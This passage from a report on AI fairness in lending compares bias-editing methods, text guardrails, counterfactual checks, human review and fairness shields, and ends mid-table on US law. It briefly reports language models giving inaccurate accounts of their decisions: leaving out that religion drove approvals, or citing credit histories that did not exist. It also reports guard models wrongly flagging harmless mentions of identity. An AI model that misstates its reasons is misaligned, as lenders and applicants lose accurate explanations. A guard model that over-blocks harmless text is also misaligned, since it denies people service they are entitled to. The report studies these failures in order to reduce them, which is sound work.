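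The cost to general ability was small. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. But the edit could change how many people a model accepted, as these averages for prompts with a description of Meta show:

| Model | White candidates accepted, before | Black candidates accepted, before | White candidates accepted, after | Black candidates accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
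| Gemma-2 27B | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. That fits Mistral Small, where the gap closed because the model accepted fewer Black candidates, but not Gemma-3 12B, which accepted both groups more often than it had accepted either before. If a lender's model did the same, the lender would make many more loans than planned, some of them probably to people who could not repay. The lender would have to reset its standards after the edit and then measure the gap again.

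Cook and Kazinnik made a similar shift in their test of mortgage interest rates. It worked well in the best cases but gave weaker results overall. With the fuller file and stated race, the average difference in Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.32 to about 0.10 percentage points, and the number of pairs with different rates fell from 31 to 10 out of 197. But with Mistral, a sparse file and the university as the only clue, the average difference fell from 0.29 to 0.16 points while the number of pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

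Their method also shifted the internal numbers for only one racial group, whichever gave the closer match. To use it, a lender would have to know each applicant's race and process applications differently by race. Karvonen and Marks's edit avoids this problem because it applies the same formula to every file.

Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that uses GPT or Claude through the developer's service does not. That lender can change only what it sends to the model and what it does with the answer.

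## Can a check on one decision at a time catch discrimination?

A lender that uses a language model through the developer's service can still check each answer before acting on it. Several companies offer software for this. Most of it was designed for chatbots and looks for forbidden content in the text.

### What text guardrails look for

Llama Guard 4 is a language model that Meta trained to classify text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template in which the developer fills in a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. The model then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The 14 standard categories include violent crimes, self-harm and false information about elections. The closest to lending discrimination is Hate, which covers text that perpetuates negative stereotypes or is hateful towards people because of a protected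 characteristic. Meta's page on the first Llama Guard also listed text that encourages discrimination. A polite denial letter doesn't express hate, perpetuate stereotypes or encourage discrimination. The category for specialised financial advice might flag a helpful letter that tells an applicant which debts to repay first.

NeMo Guardrails is a software library from the chip maker NVIDIA that connects a language model to various checks. One check is a safety model whose 23 categories, listed in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), include "Hate/Identity Hate", "Illegal Activity" and "High Risk Gov Decision Making". The last of these seems, from its name, to cover decisions by governments rather than private lenders. Another check sends the output to a second language model with a question. The example in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* is "Is this output illegal, unethical,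 or harmful to any person?", and a longer version forbids "racially insensitive content".

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar product called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines hate to include text that discriminates against a person or group based on an identity such as race or gender. This definition comes closest to covering an unfair loan decision, but the filter still has to find the discrimination in the text.

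None of these products has a standard category for unfair decisions that are worded neutrally. Meta and NVIDIA both let developers write their own categories, so a lender could add one. It probably wouldn't help much, because a denial letter rarely contains the information needed to judge whether the denial was fair.

### What one denial can show

In the earlier example of a lender with two groups of applicants, 120 of the 440 people denied in group B would have repaid, but nothing in their notices would distinguish them from the other 320. Knowing each applicant's group would not help either. In group A, 80 of the 220 people denied would have repaid, so any one denial is more likely to be a mistake in A (36%) than in B (27%). Yet applicants who would repay are denied at twice the rate in B, a disparity that appears only when someone compares many decisions.

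A single denial is also weak evidence of different treatment. Suppose a fair model denies 20% of applicants with a certain kind of file, whatever their race, and a biased model denies 30% of the Black applicants with such files. One denial of a Black applicant is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from the biased model. But if a model denies 30 out of 100 such applicants, that result is

(0.30 / 0.20)³⁰ × (0.70 / 0.80)⁷⁰ ≈ 17

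times as likely to come from the biased model. A guardrail that keeps no record of past decisions cannot collect this evidence.

Some discrimination does leave traces in a single case, and a lender can look for them with stronger checks than a content filter.

### Checking the stated reasons

The simplest of these checks prohibits certain reasons. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for exact words and whole topics, which a lender could use to block any denial that mentions religion or nationality. This would catch a model that openly gives a forbidden reason.

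But models often don't give the reason for a decision. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing the applicant's religion had changed the decision.

A word filter could also penalise the wrong model. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds in its reasoning about loans, but as irrelevant to the decision. A filter applied to the models' reasoning would block Grok's answers and pass most of Claude's. (Amazon's guardrails check only the final response.) A list of forbidden reasons would also miss some proxies. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved applicants 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often when the file suggested good English, which could disadvantage immigrants without any mention of where they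 come from.

A better check compares the reason with the applicant's file. NeMo Guardrails can ask a second model whether the evidence supports a response, and block the response if the score is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Amazon's version, the developer turns a written policy into rules in formal logic, and the software tests each response against them, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. The AWS News Blog demonstrates this with a mortgage approval policy. Checks of this kind should catch many invented reasons, such as the credit histories that Agarwal and colleagues' models cited when the files contained none.

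Checks on single decisions would miss a true reason that the model applies unevenly. Suppose the lender's policy is to deny anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45% unless they have "strong savings". If the model counts $20,000 as strong for White applicants but not for Black ones, every denial letter gives a true reason, and every denial appears to follow the policy. The lender could fix this by defining strong savings as $15,000 or more, but the check would then enforce the policy even if it is unfair. If the lender also refuses all mortgages under $150,000 and has no good reason for doing so, the check will ensure that the model applies this rule to everyone, and the disparate impact will remain.

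### A second model as judge

A lender could instead ask a second language model whether each decision is fair. Models are fairly good at identifying the reasons a response states. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether a response had cited a particular factor, the best ones agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time. But a second model given only the denial letter cannot detect a reason that the first model left out.

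If the judge model also sees the applicant's file, it is in effect deciding the application again. Disagreement between the two models may be a useful sign that the case is borderline and needs a closer look. But if the judge makes better decisions, the lender might as well use it to make the original ones. And if both models learned from similar text, they will probably share some biases and agree on some unfair denials.

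The judge can also respond to details that should not matter. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff from transcripts. The researchers changed details such as a worker's name, pronouns or politeness, and used another model to confirm that the conversation's meaning had not changed. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, report that the judgments reversed in 5.4% to 13% of cases across 18 models. Some of those reversals may be reasonable, since politeness can matter in a call centre, but a worker's name should not affect the grade.

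A judge that checks for several problems at once can be hard to interpret. The GOV.UK Chat team considered making a separate model call for each check, which would have been more transparent, but chose a single call because it was faster and cheaper. The team listed one drawback as the risk that a complex prompt would fail. A lender that needs to know why a decision was held back might prefer to pay for separate calls.

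### Rerunning the application with one detail changed

The most direct check for disparate treatment is to run a counterfactual pair, two applications that differ only in a protected trait, before the decision takes effect. This check doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models on 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including lending. Changing the name or another sign of identity in a case reversed 2.2% of decisions on average. The rate ranged from zero in Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 to 5% in Qwen3-32B. But trivial changes, such as different punctuation or a synonym, also reversed about 5% of decisions.

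This makes a single reversal hard to interpret. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, 20 reverse because of the name and 50 for no good reason. The guardrail then raises 70 alarms, 50 of them false. The true noise is probably lower, because changing a name also changes the wording and should cause at least as many reversals as changing a comma. A lender could measure the noise by running each version several times, but this would cost more.

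The lender also needs a rule for what to do when the two answers differ. One option is to approve the loan if the model approves either version:

final decision = approve if M(file with name 1) = approve or M(file with name 2) = approve

The result is the same whichever of the two names is real. However, the rule also loosens the lender's standards. In Bowen and colleagues' test of GPT-4 Turbo, it would have approved at least 96% of each group, the rate for White applicants. Removing the name before the file reaches the model gives the same equality with one call instead of two, and without the extra approvals. The main advantage of rerunning the application is that it shows the lender how often the name would have changed the decision.

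The check only works for a signal that the lender can change without changing anything relevant to the loan. An address is harder to swap than a name, because changing it also changes which housing market the loan depends on. If a model learned from past underwriters to give certain neighbourhoods lower scores, it will deny an application from one of them under either name.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried having the language model only copy facts such as the credit score and debt ratio into a form, while a simple program made the decision using fixed rules. This reduced reversals in seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49% across all nine. Reversals fell from 5.5% to zero in Kimi-K2.5 but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% in GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently. These figures include reversals caused by the prestige of a source or by positive and negative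 phrasing, so they don't measure how much the method reduces racial bias. The method is also close to a traditional credit scorecard, which can apply the same rules to everyone and still leave a large gap between groups.

### Human reviewers

A person who reviews decisions one at a time has much the same evidence as the software, and may have biases of their own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

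The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with other facts, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both gender and nationality.

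Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. About a third got no AI advice, a third got advice from a fair model and a third got advice from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is not far from tossing a coin. But the advice still affected their choices:

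| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The reviewers therefore failed to remove the generic models' bias against women, and they kept a nationality bias that the fair models did not have. Bias may be even harder to notice in real lending, because a loan reviewer often sees only one file, while the participants could compare two applicants side by side. But only a few euros were at stake, and professionals might take more care with real loans.

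People followed biased advice much more closely in a hiring experiment cited by *BiasLab* (2026). They chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, but without the AI they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. The warning in the Commission's experiment does not explain the difference well, because participants there followed the fair models just as rarely as the biased ones. How much reviewers defer to an AI probably depends a lot on the task and on how the AI presents its advice.

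Human reviewers can correct an algorithm's mistakes. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who did so, but it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. The child welfare experts may have done better because people in that job often know things about a family that are missing from the algorithm's data. Similarly, a loan reviewer who can call the applicant might learn that three missed payments followed a hospital stay, and so could add more than a reviewer who only rereads the file.

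Another problem is that a loan reviewer can learn whether an approval turned out to be right, but hardly ever whether a denial did. Participants in the Commission's study said they needed this kind of feedback on their decisions. The evidence on human review is still thin. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of humans, AI and the two together, even in hiring.

### When the guardrail itself is unfair

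A text guardrail can also treat applicants unequally. Meta's instructions require the user's message to be included when Llama Guard checks a model's answer. An applicant's way of writing could therefore affect whether the guardrail blocks the lender's reply, even if the reply is harmless.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested several filters on image-generation requests written in standard American English and five other varieties of English. One open filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless requests, but it missed more of the harmful ones in dialect, catching 30.0% in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

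To check whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling, the researchers added random typos that changed the text about as much as the dialect did. The filters responded differently to dialect than to typos. Training NSFW-T on equal numbers of examples from each variety reduced the gap, so the problem seems to come largely from the training data. These rates probably don't carry over to lending, because NSFW-T is a small filter from 2022 and loan applications are very different from requests for images. But the results show that a filter can react to how someone writes rather than what they mean.

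Newer guard models have similar problems across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, including two current guard models, on telling hateful statements from harmless ones that used similar words in 11 languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. The more capable systems were better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. Meta says that Llama Guard 4 works best in English and leaves it to developers to test other languages, so a lender with many Spanish-speaking customers would have to test it in Spanish.

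Merely mentioning an identity can also trigger a false alarm. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), someone wrote that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Two of the three general-purpose models whose answers the paper shows flagged this as harmful. An applicant who mentions a same-sex spouse when explaining a joint loan could run into the same problem. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that models were too cautious about harmless requests that mentioned prominent identity groups.

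Whether a guardrail blocks an applicant's message may also depend on which product the lender chose. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models on text about gender identities, measuring their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only 0.30 to 0.34 with either of them.

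A lender can test for these problems by sending the guardrail the same harmless messages in different dialects and languages, with and without mentions of identity, and counting how many it blocks. Making the guardrail less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let through more of the abusive text it is good at catching.

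## Can a guardrail that tracks approval rates by group make outcomes fair?

A guardrail that counts decisions by group can close a gap in approval rates, which no check on single decisions can do. But it doesn't make the model better at predicting who will repay, so the decisions it changes will leave someone worse off. Who that is depends on how the lender chooses which decisions to change.

### A separate cutoff for each group

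In the simplest version, the lender works out a rule in advance. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a finished model so that it meets equal opportunity or equalised odds. The lender needs past repayment records for each group to set the rule, but only each new applicant's score and group to apply it.

In the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 applicants each, the model gives only four scores. The table shows the effect of lowering the cutoff in each group.

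| Lowest score approved | Repayers approved in A | Defaulters approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 72% | 12% | 32% | 2% |
| 0.80 (present cutoff) | 90% | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 99% | 84% | 91% | 44% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair of percentages. Here, no cutoff for A gives the same pair as any cutoff for B, unless the lender approves everyone or no one.

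Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery between two cutoffs. The lender approves everyone above the higher cutoff, denies everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. In the example, the lender could leave B's approvals unchanged, approve all 600 people in A who scored 0.96, and randomly choose 80 of the 180 who scored 0.80. It would then approve 640 of A's 800 repayers (80%) and 40 of its 200 defaulters (20%), the same rates as in B.

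Suppose the lender wants to approve 90% of repayers in both groups instead. In B, that means also approving 42.5% of defaulters. To match that rate in A, the lender would have to approve 85 defaulters instead of 60, without approving any more repayers. The group with the least accurate predictions therefore limits how accurate the lender's decisions can be in both groups.

Equal opportunity is easier to meet because only the approval rates for repayers have to match. One cutoff for each group is enough when scores vary smoothly. With only four possible scores, the lender would still need a small lottery, randomly approving 150 of the 160 people in group B who scored 0.40.

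### When the guardrail has no score

Some models, including many language models, return only a yes or a no. A guardrail that receives nothing else can only reverse decisions at random within each group. To raise B's approval rate from 56% to A's 78%, it would have to reverse 220 of the 440 denials. Of the 440 people denied, 120 would repay, so a random half would include about 60 people who would repay and 160 who would default.

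The table compares this with choosing the 220 by score. The last row assumes a more accurate model, which finds 100 repayers among the next 220 people.

| How the lender chooses the 220 | Extra repayers | Extra defaulters | B's repayers approved | Default rate among B's approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 80% | 14.3% |
| At random | 60 | 160 | 90% | 30.8% |
| By the present score | 76 | 144 | 93% | 28.7% |
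| By a more accurate score | 100 | 120 | 97% | 25.6% |

With random reversals, B's approval rate matches A's, both overall and among applicants who would repay. But the lender now approves 60% of B's applicants who would default, compared with 30% of A's, and the default rate among B's approved borrowers has more than doubled.

### Who bears the cost?

Suppose the lender breaks even on applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, which is why it put its cutoff there. A default then costs it three times what it earns on a repaid loan. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit, the lender's present profit is 780 units. It can close each gap either by lending more in B or by lending less in A, using the present scores:

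| Change | Lender's profit | Repayers newly denied in A | Extra defaults in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates, more loans in B | −356 | 0 | 144 |
| Equal approval rates, fewer loans in A | −70 | 182 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity, more loans in B | −210 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal opportunity, fewer loans in A | −20 | 80 | 0 |

Hardt and colleagues intended their measures to make the lender bear the cost of poor prediction. In this example, that happens only if the lender approves more people in B. But their method picks the adjustment that costs the lender least, which here means denying 100 more people in A. A lender that wants the adjustment to help B would need an extra rule, such as never turning an approval into a denial.

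Lending more in B would reduce the lender's profit and harm the borrowers who default. The lender would lose money on B as a whole if it equalised approval rates this way, so it might raise its prices or stop advertising there.

### How a fairness shield chooses its overrides

Fixed cutoffs equalise approval rates only on average, so a batch of 100 decisions can still show a large gap between groups. Cano and colleagues designed fairness shields, which guarantee that the gap is within a limit after a set number of decisions.

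For each applicant, the shield receives three facts: the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. The lender can give every override the same cost, which keeps the number of overrides low. It could also set a higher cost when the model is more confident, so that the shield mostly changes borderline cases. To track demographic parity, the shield needs only four counters, for the applicants and approvals in each group:

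gap = | approvals in A / applicants in A − approvals in B / applicants in B |

The program plans its overrides by working backward from the last decision. After that decision, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. At each earlier point, the program considers every possible next applicant and picks the cheaper of two options:

cost from here = average of min(cost after following the model, override cost + cost after overriding)

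*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), gives a hiring example that works equally well for loans. In the loan version, the gap between two groups' approval rates may be at most 20 percentage points after 50 applicants. After 48, the lender has approved 12 of 24 people in group A and 17 of 24 in group B, a gap of 20.8 points. The next applicant is from group B, and the model recommends approval.

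If the shield follows the model and approves the current applicant, B's approval rate rises to 18 out of 25, or 72%. The lender must then deny the last applicant if they are from B and approve them if they are from A, whatever the model recommends. If the shield denies the current applicant instead, B's rate falls to 68%, and any decision on the last applicant will meet the limit.

Suppose the model recommends approving the current applicant and is equally likely to recommend approval or denial for the last one. If the shield follows the model now, it will have to override it on the last applicant half the time. If each override costs 1, following the model now has an expected cost of 0.5 and overriding it now costs 1, so the shield approves the current applicant. If overriding now costs only 0.3, because the model's confidence about this applicant was low, the shield denies them.

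The program needs only the counters, not the full history, so it can calculate everything in advance. This took about a second for 100 decisions. But the number of counter combinations grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of decisions, so planning for 10,000 decisions could take 100 million times as much computation. A large lender would have to use shorter periods or a simpler method.

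The guarantee holds for every possible order of applicants, even if the shield's forecasts are wrong. Bad forecasts only make the overrides more disruptive than necessary. But denying everyone would also keep the gap in approval rates at zero, so the guarantee alone isn't evidence that applicants are better off.

The guarantee can also force extreme decisions when one group is rare. Suppose the approval rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 decisions, and the first 99 applicants are all from A. If the last applicant is from B, B's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%. To allow for this, the shield must have A's rate at or below 10%, or at or above 90%, by the time it has made 99 decisions. This sequence of applicants is very unlikely, but a milder version of the problem can arise with any small group.

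### What happened in tests

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard datasets. They trained models in five ways, four of which were meant to make the models fairer, and tried limits from 5 to 20 points. Without a shield, the models broke the limit on demographic parity in 44% of cases and the limit on equal opportunity in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either limit at the end of the sequence.

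Some of those violations were probably due to chance. If an even-handed model approves half of all applicants, and 50 people from each group apply, the gap between the groups' approval rates will exceed 10 percentage points more than a quarter of the time. A shield with a tight limit will therefore reverse some decisions only to offset chance differences.

The next table shows how much accuracy the ordinary models lost with a limit of 10 points, as a percentage of their accuracy without a shield.

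| Dataset and characteristic | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting high income), gender | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% |

The loss for Bank Marketing under demographic parity is probably due to the small size of its minority age group. Only 2.6% of the people in the dataset belong to that group, so a sequence of 100 includes two or three of them, and a single decision can move their approval rate by a third or a half.

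The German Credit result is the most worrying for lenders. The ordinary model was right about 75% of the time, and a 54% loss in accuracy brings that down to about 34%, which is worse than tossing a coin. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so accuracy could fall that low only if the shield denied roughly half of them or more. A likely reason is that the shield had to decide before it knew who would repay, and denying nearly everyone is a safe way to keep approval rates for repayers equal across groups.

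Loosening the limit to 20 points reduced the loss on German Credit to 24.6%. The losses for demographic parity were mostly small at every limit, so a shield that equalises approval rates looks much more practical than one that enforces equal opportunity.

### Fair periods can add up to an unfair total

A lender that restarts its shield every month or quarter can meet the limit in every period and still have a large gap in approval rates over the year. Cano Córdoba gives an extreme case. In one period, 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply, and the lender denies them all. In the next, 99 people from group A and 1 from group B apply, and the lender approves them all. Neither period has a gap, but over both periods the lender has approved 99% of group A's applicants and 1% of group B's.

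Something similar could happen at a real lender. Suppose it approves half of the applicants from each group while interest rates are high, when 20 people from A and 80 from B apply. After rates fall, it approves 90% of each group, and 80 people from A and 20 from B apply. Over both periods, it has approved 82% of A and 58% of B. It is debatable whether this is unfair, because everyone had the same chance of approval as others who applied at the time. But a regulator that looks at annual totals would find a gap of 24 percentage points.

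The problem cannot arise if each group has the same number of applicants in every period, but a lender can't control that. A lender can solve the problem by keeping both groups' approval rates within a fixed band. If group A's rate is between 60% and 70% in every period, its overall rate must be too. Another solution is to use the totals from all earlier periods to plan each new one.

Cano and colleagues compared these approaches over ten periods of 50 decisions:

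| Type of shield | Met the demographic parity limit | Met the equal opportunity limit | Accuracy lost (Adult, gender, demographic parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts each period | 95.7% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% | 11.9% |
| Uses running totals | 100% | 100% | 1.4% |

The fixed band did worst partly because a group sometimes had too few applicants in a period for any set of decisions to stay within the band, and the shield then stopped intervening. The version with running totals can also fail in rare cases, although it never did in these tests. It needs a new calculation each period, which is a minor problem for a lender that can wait a few seconds.

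### Overriding by probability

A fairness shield may do nothing for a long time and then override several decisions in a row as the gap reaches the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, proposed a gentler method. When a decision would push the gap further from a chosen target, an energy shield overrides it with a probability that grows with the distance from the target. One of the formulas they used is

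P(override) = 1 − e^(−128 × distance²)

If the target is a gap of zero, the shield overrides about 5% of such decisions when the gap is 2 points, 27% when it is 5 points and 72% when it is 10 points.

The gap settles where the model's tendency to widen it balances the shield's overrides. Let d be the model's own gap and q the probability of an override at that point. The shield turns a share q of A's approvals into denials and the same share of B's denials into approvals, so

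final gap = d − q × (1 + d)

In the two-group example, d is 0.22, so a final gap of zero requires q = 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.18. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 64%. But the overrides ignore applicants' scores, so the shield would turn away about 130 people in A who would have repaid. In B, it would approve about 22 people who would repay and 58 who would default.

A shield with a target of zero would not quite close the gap, because it overrides fewer decisions as the gap shrinks. With the formula above, the gap would settle at about 3.6 points. To reach zero, the designer has to set the target to a small gap in the opposite direction.

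Cano and colleagues prove two guarantees for energy shields. In the long run, the gap almost certainly converges to the value the designer chose, if the model's approval rates stay the same. In the short run, the chance that the gap is outside a wider tolerated range falls exponentially as the number of decisions grows.

The short-run guarantee applies only if the model's own gap is already inside the tolerated range, so it would not cover a 15-point limit for the lender in the example. Even where the guarantee applies, the general bound is loose. With two groups of equal size, a final gap of zero and a tolerance of 15 points, the bound falls below 5% only after more than 10,000 decisions.

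Energy shields did much better than this bound in practice. Across 18 combinations of dataset, characteristic and training method, their average gap after 500 people was 2.6 points. The fairness shield that uses running totals left a gap of 7.2 points, but it made 5.9 overrides on average, compared with 24.7 for the energy shield. These differences are partly due to the settings, because the fairness shield had a limit of 15 points while the energy shield was set to keep the long-run gap to at most 7.5.

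### When the lender has to guess the group

All these methods require data on each applicant's group, which US lenders often don't have outside mortgages. Lenders could estimate the group from names and addresses, but mistakes would hide part of the gap between groups.

Suppose the lender mislabels 20% of each group in the example as belonging to the other, and the errors are unrelated to applicants' finances. The true approval gap is 22 points, but the lender measures only 13. If the guardrail then reverses a third of the denials among applicants labeled as group B, the measured gap disappears. The true gap is still about 12 points, because many of the extra approvals went to people in group A, and some people in group B were labeled as A and so couldn't have their denials reversed.

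The shields described here also compare only two groups at a time. A mortgage lender may need to compare several racial groups, as well as applicants of different sexes and ages. Closing one gap can widen another, for example if most of the extra approvals for Black applicants go to men. Cano and colleagues leave shields for more than two groups to future work.

### Identical applicants, different answers

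A shield can treat two people from the same group with identical files differently because of when they apply. In Cano Córdoba's example, the shield might approve someone from B as the 10th applicant but deny the same person as the 49th. An energy shield also adds chance, since it might override only one of two identical decisions made at the same moment. Fixed cutoffs avoid both problems unless they need a lottery.

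Being approved by luck is easier to accept than being denied by luck. When a shield turns an approval into a denial, nothing in the applicant's file explains the decision, and the applicant can do nothing to improve their chances next time. (The lender would also struggle to write an honest adverse action notice.)

The lender could allow only changes from denial to approval, but it would lose the guarantee that the gap in approval rates stays within the limit. Suppose B's approval rate is already as far above A's as the limit allows, and the last applicant is from B. If the model recommends approval, only a denial can keep the gap within the limit.

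### Repayment comes too late

A shield for equal opportunity also has a problem with timing. In the tests, soon after each decision, it received data on whether the person was a good risk. A lender that makes 500 decisions a month and waits two years to see who defaults will make 12,000 decisions before it has the first outcomes. By then, the economy and the applicants may have changed.

The shield could use the model's predictions of repayment instead. But if the model underestimates how likely people in group B are to repay, the gap will look smaller than it is, and the shield will make too few corrections.

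### The model underneath stays the same

Post-processing can do as well as retraining. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score makes the best possible use of all the information about each applicant, including their group, no other method of meeting equalised odds can beat adjusting the score's decisions afterwards. If the score is close to the best possible, so are the adjusted decisions.

Real credit scores may fall well short of that, especially for people with little credit history, and lenders generally can't use an applicant's race to improve them. A cutoff can't supply information that the score lacks. When the guardrail in the example reversed 220 denials at random, nearly three quarters of the new borrowers defaulted, while 60 of the people still denied would have repaid. The lender could help those 60 only by finding better evidence about them, such as a record of rent payments.

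With equal numbers of applicants from each group, the energy shield in the example would also keep changing about 11% of all decisions for as long as the lender used the same model. Fairer models generally need fewer corrections. On the Adult dataset with gender as the characteristic, the shield with running totals made 10.4 overrides for an ordinary model and 1.6 for one trained to equalise approval rates.

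A guardrail can, however, help the lender improve the model. When it turns a denial into an approval, the lender learns whether someone the model rejected would have repaid. Random reversals are especially useful because they give a representative sample of everyone the model rejected in a group. If 60 of 220 such borrowers repay, the lender can estimate that about 27% of all the people it denied in that group would have repaid. If the figure is instead 80%, the model is badly wrong about them, and the lender should retrain it.

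### What happens to the new borrowers

Extra approvals help people only if they can repay. In the earlier calculation based on Liu and colleagues' model of delayed impact, equalising approval rates lowered group B's average credit score by 5.8 points when the lender chose the new borrowers by the lending model's score. If a guardrail chose them at random, the average would fall by 9 points. With the more accurate lending model, it would fall by only 1 point.

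Shields could also make the approval gap harder to limit over time. If extra defaults lower credit scores in B, the model will recommend fewer approvals in that group, and the shield will have to override more denials to keep the gap within its limit, which could lead to more defaults. Cano and colleagues assume that the mix of applicants and recommendations stays constant, so their tests would not show this. They suggest that a shield could account for such changes, but it would need a forecast of how each decision affects later applicants.

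The effect can be the opposite if the model has been underestimating people in B. As the new borrowers built up better credit records, the model would recommend more of them for approval without any override. A lender could find out which is happening by starting with a few extra loans and tracking the borrowers' payments before it tightens the limit.

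## Does the law allow decisions to be adjusted by group, and what does it require of lenders?

In the US, it is generally illegal for a lender to change a loan decision because of the applicant's race, even to close a gap between groups. Suppose a guardrail sets a minimum score of 660 for White applicants and 640 for Black applicants. The lender would then deny a White applicant who scored 650 but approve a Black applicant with the same score. This is disparate treatment, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits. A fairness shield that overrides decisions to balance approval rates by race has the same problem.

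### Arguments over adjusting by group

One argument for adjusting decisions by group is that a single cutoff can treat groups unequally. If women who score 650 repay as often as men who score 670, a single cutoff holds women to a higher standard. But using group data doesn't always help the group that gets fewer loans, as Coots and colleagues found for Black applicants.

Supporters also argue that group adjustments can make up for past exclusion. Opponents reply that lenders should judge each applicant on their own finances, and that someone denied because of their race is wronged whatever the lender's motive. Both sides can appeal to the purpose Congress gave in 1974, quoted in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which was for lenders to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers without regard" to protected characteristics.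 Supporters can point to "equally available", which is about results, and opponents to "without regard", which is about ignoring the characteristic.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits governments, not private lenders, so it matters mainly when a government rule pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. ECOA is the legal obstacle for a private lender that wants to adjust decisions by group.

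The timing of an adjustment may matter too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court accepted that an employer may consider the effects on different groups while it designs a test. But it held that discarding the results afterwards was unlawful disparate treatment unless the employer had strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. *Ricci* was about employment, so it is only a rough guide to lending, but a guardrail that overrides finished decisions by race looks more like discarding exam results than designing a test.

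ECOA has exceptions, including one for age. A statistically sound scoring system may consider age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants (those aged 62 or over). A lender therefore has more room to favour elderly applicants than a racial group.

The statute also allows special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. Until July 2026, a bank with a suitable written plan could limit such a program to members of one racial group. The CFPB has now prohibited for-profit lenders from limiting these programs by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* (National Mortgage News). On 18 November 2026, California joined other states in a letter opposing a federal housing department investigation of Wells Fargo's special purpose credit program, according to *Attorney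 General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Guardrails that don't use race

Many of the guardrails described so far never use the applicant's group to make a decision:

| Design | Does the applicant's race affect the decision? |
|---|---|
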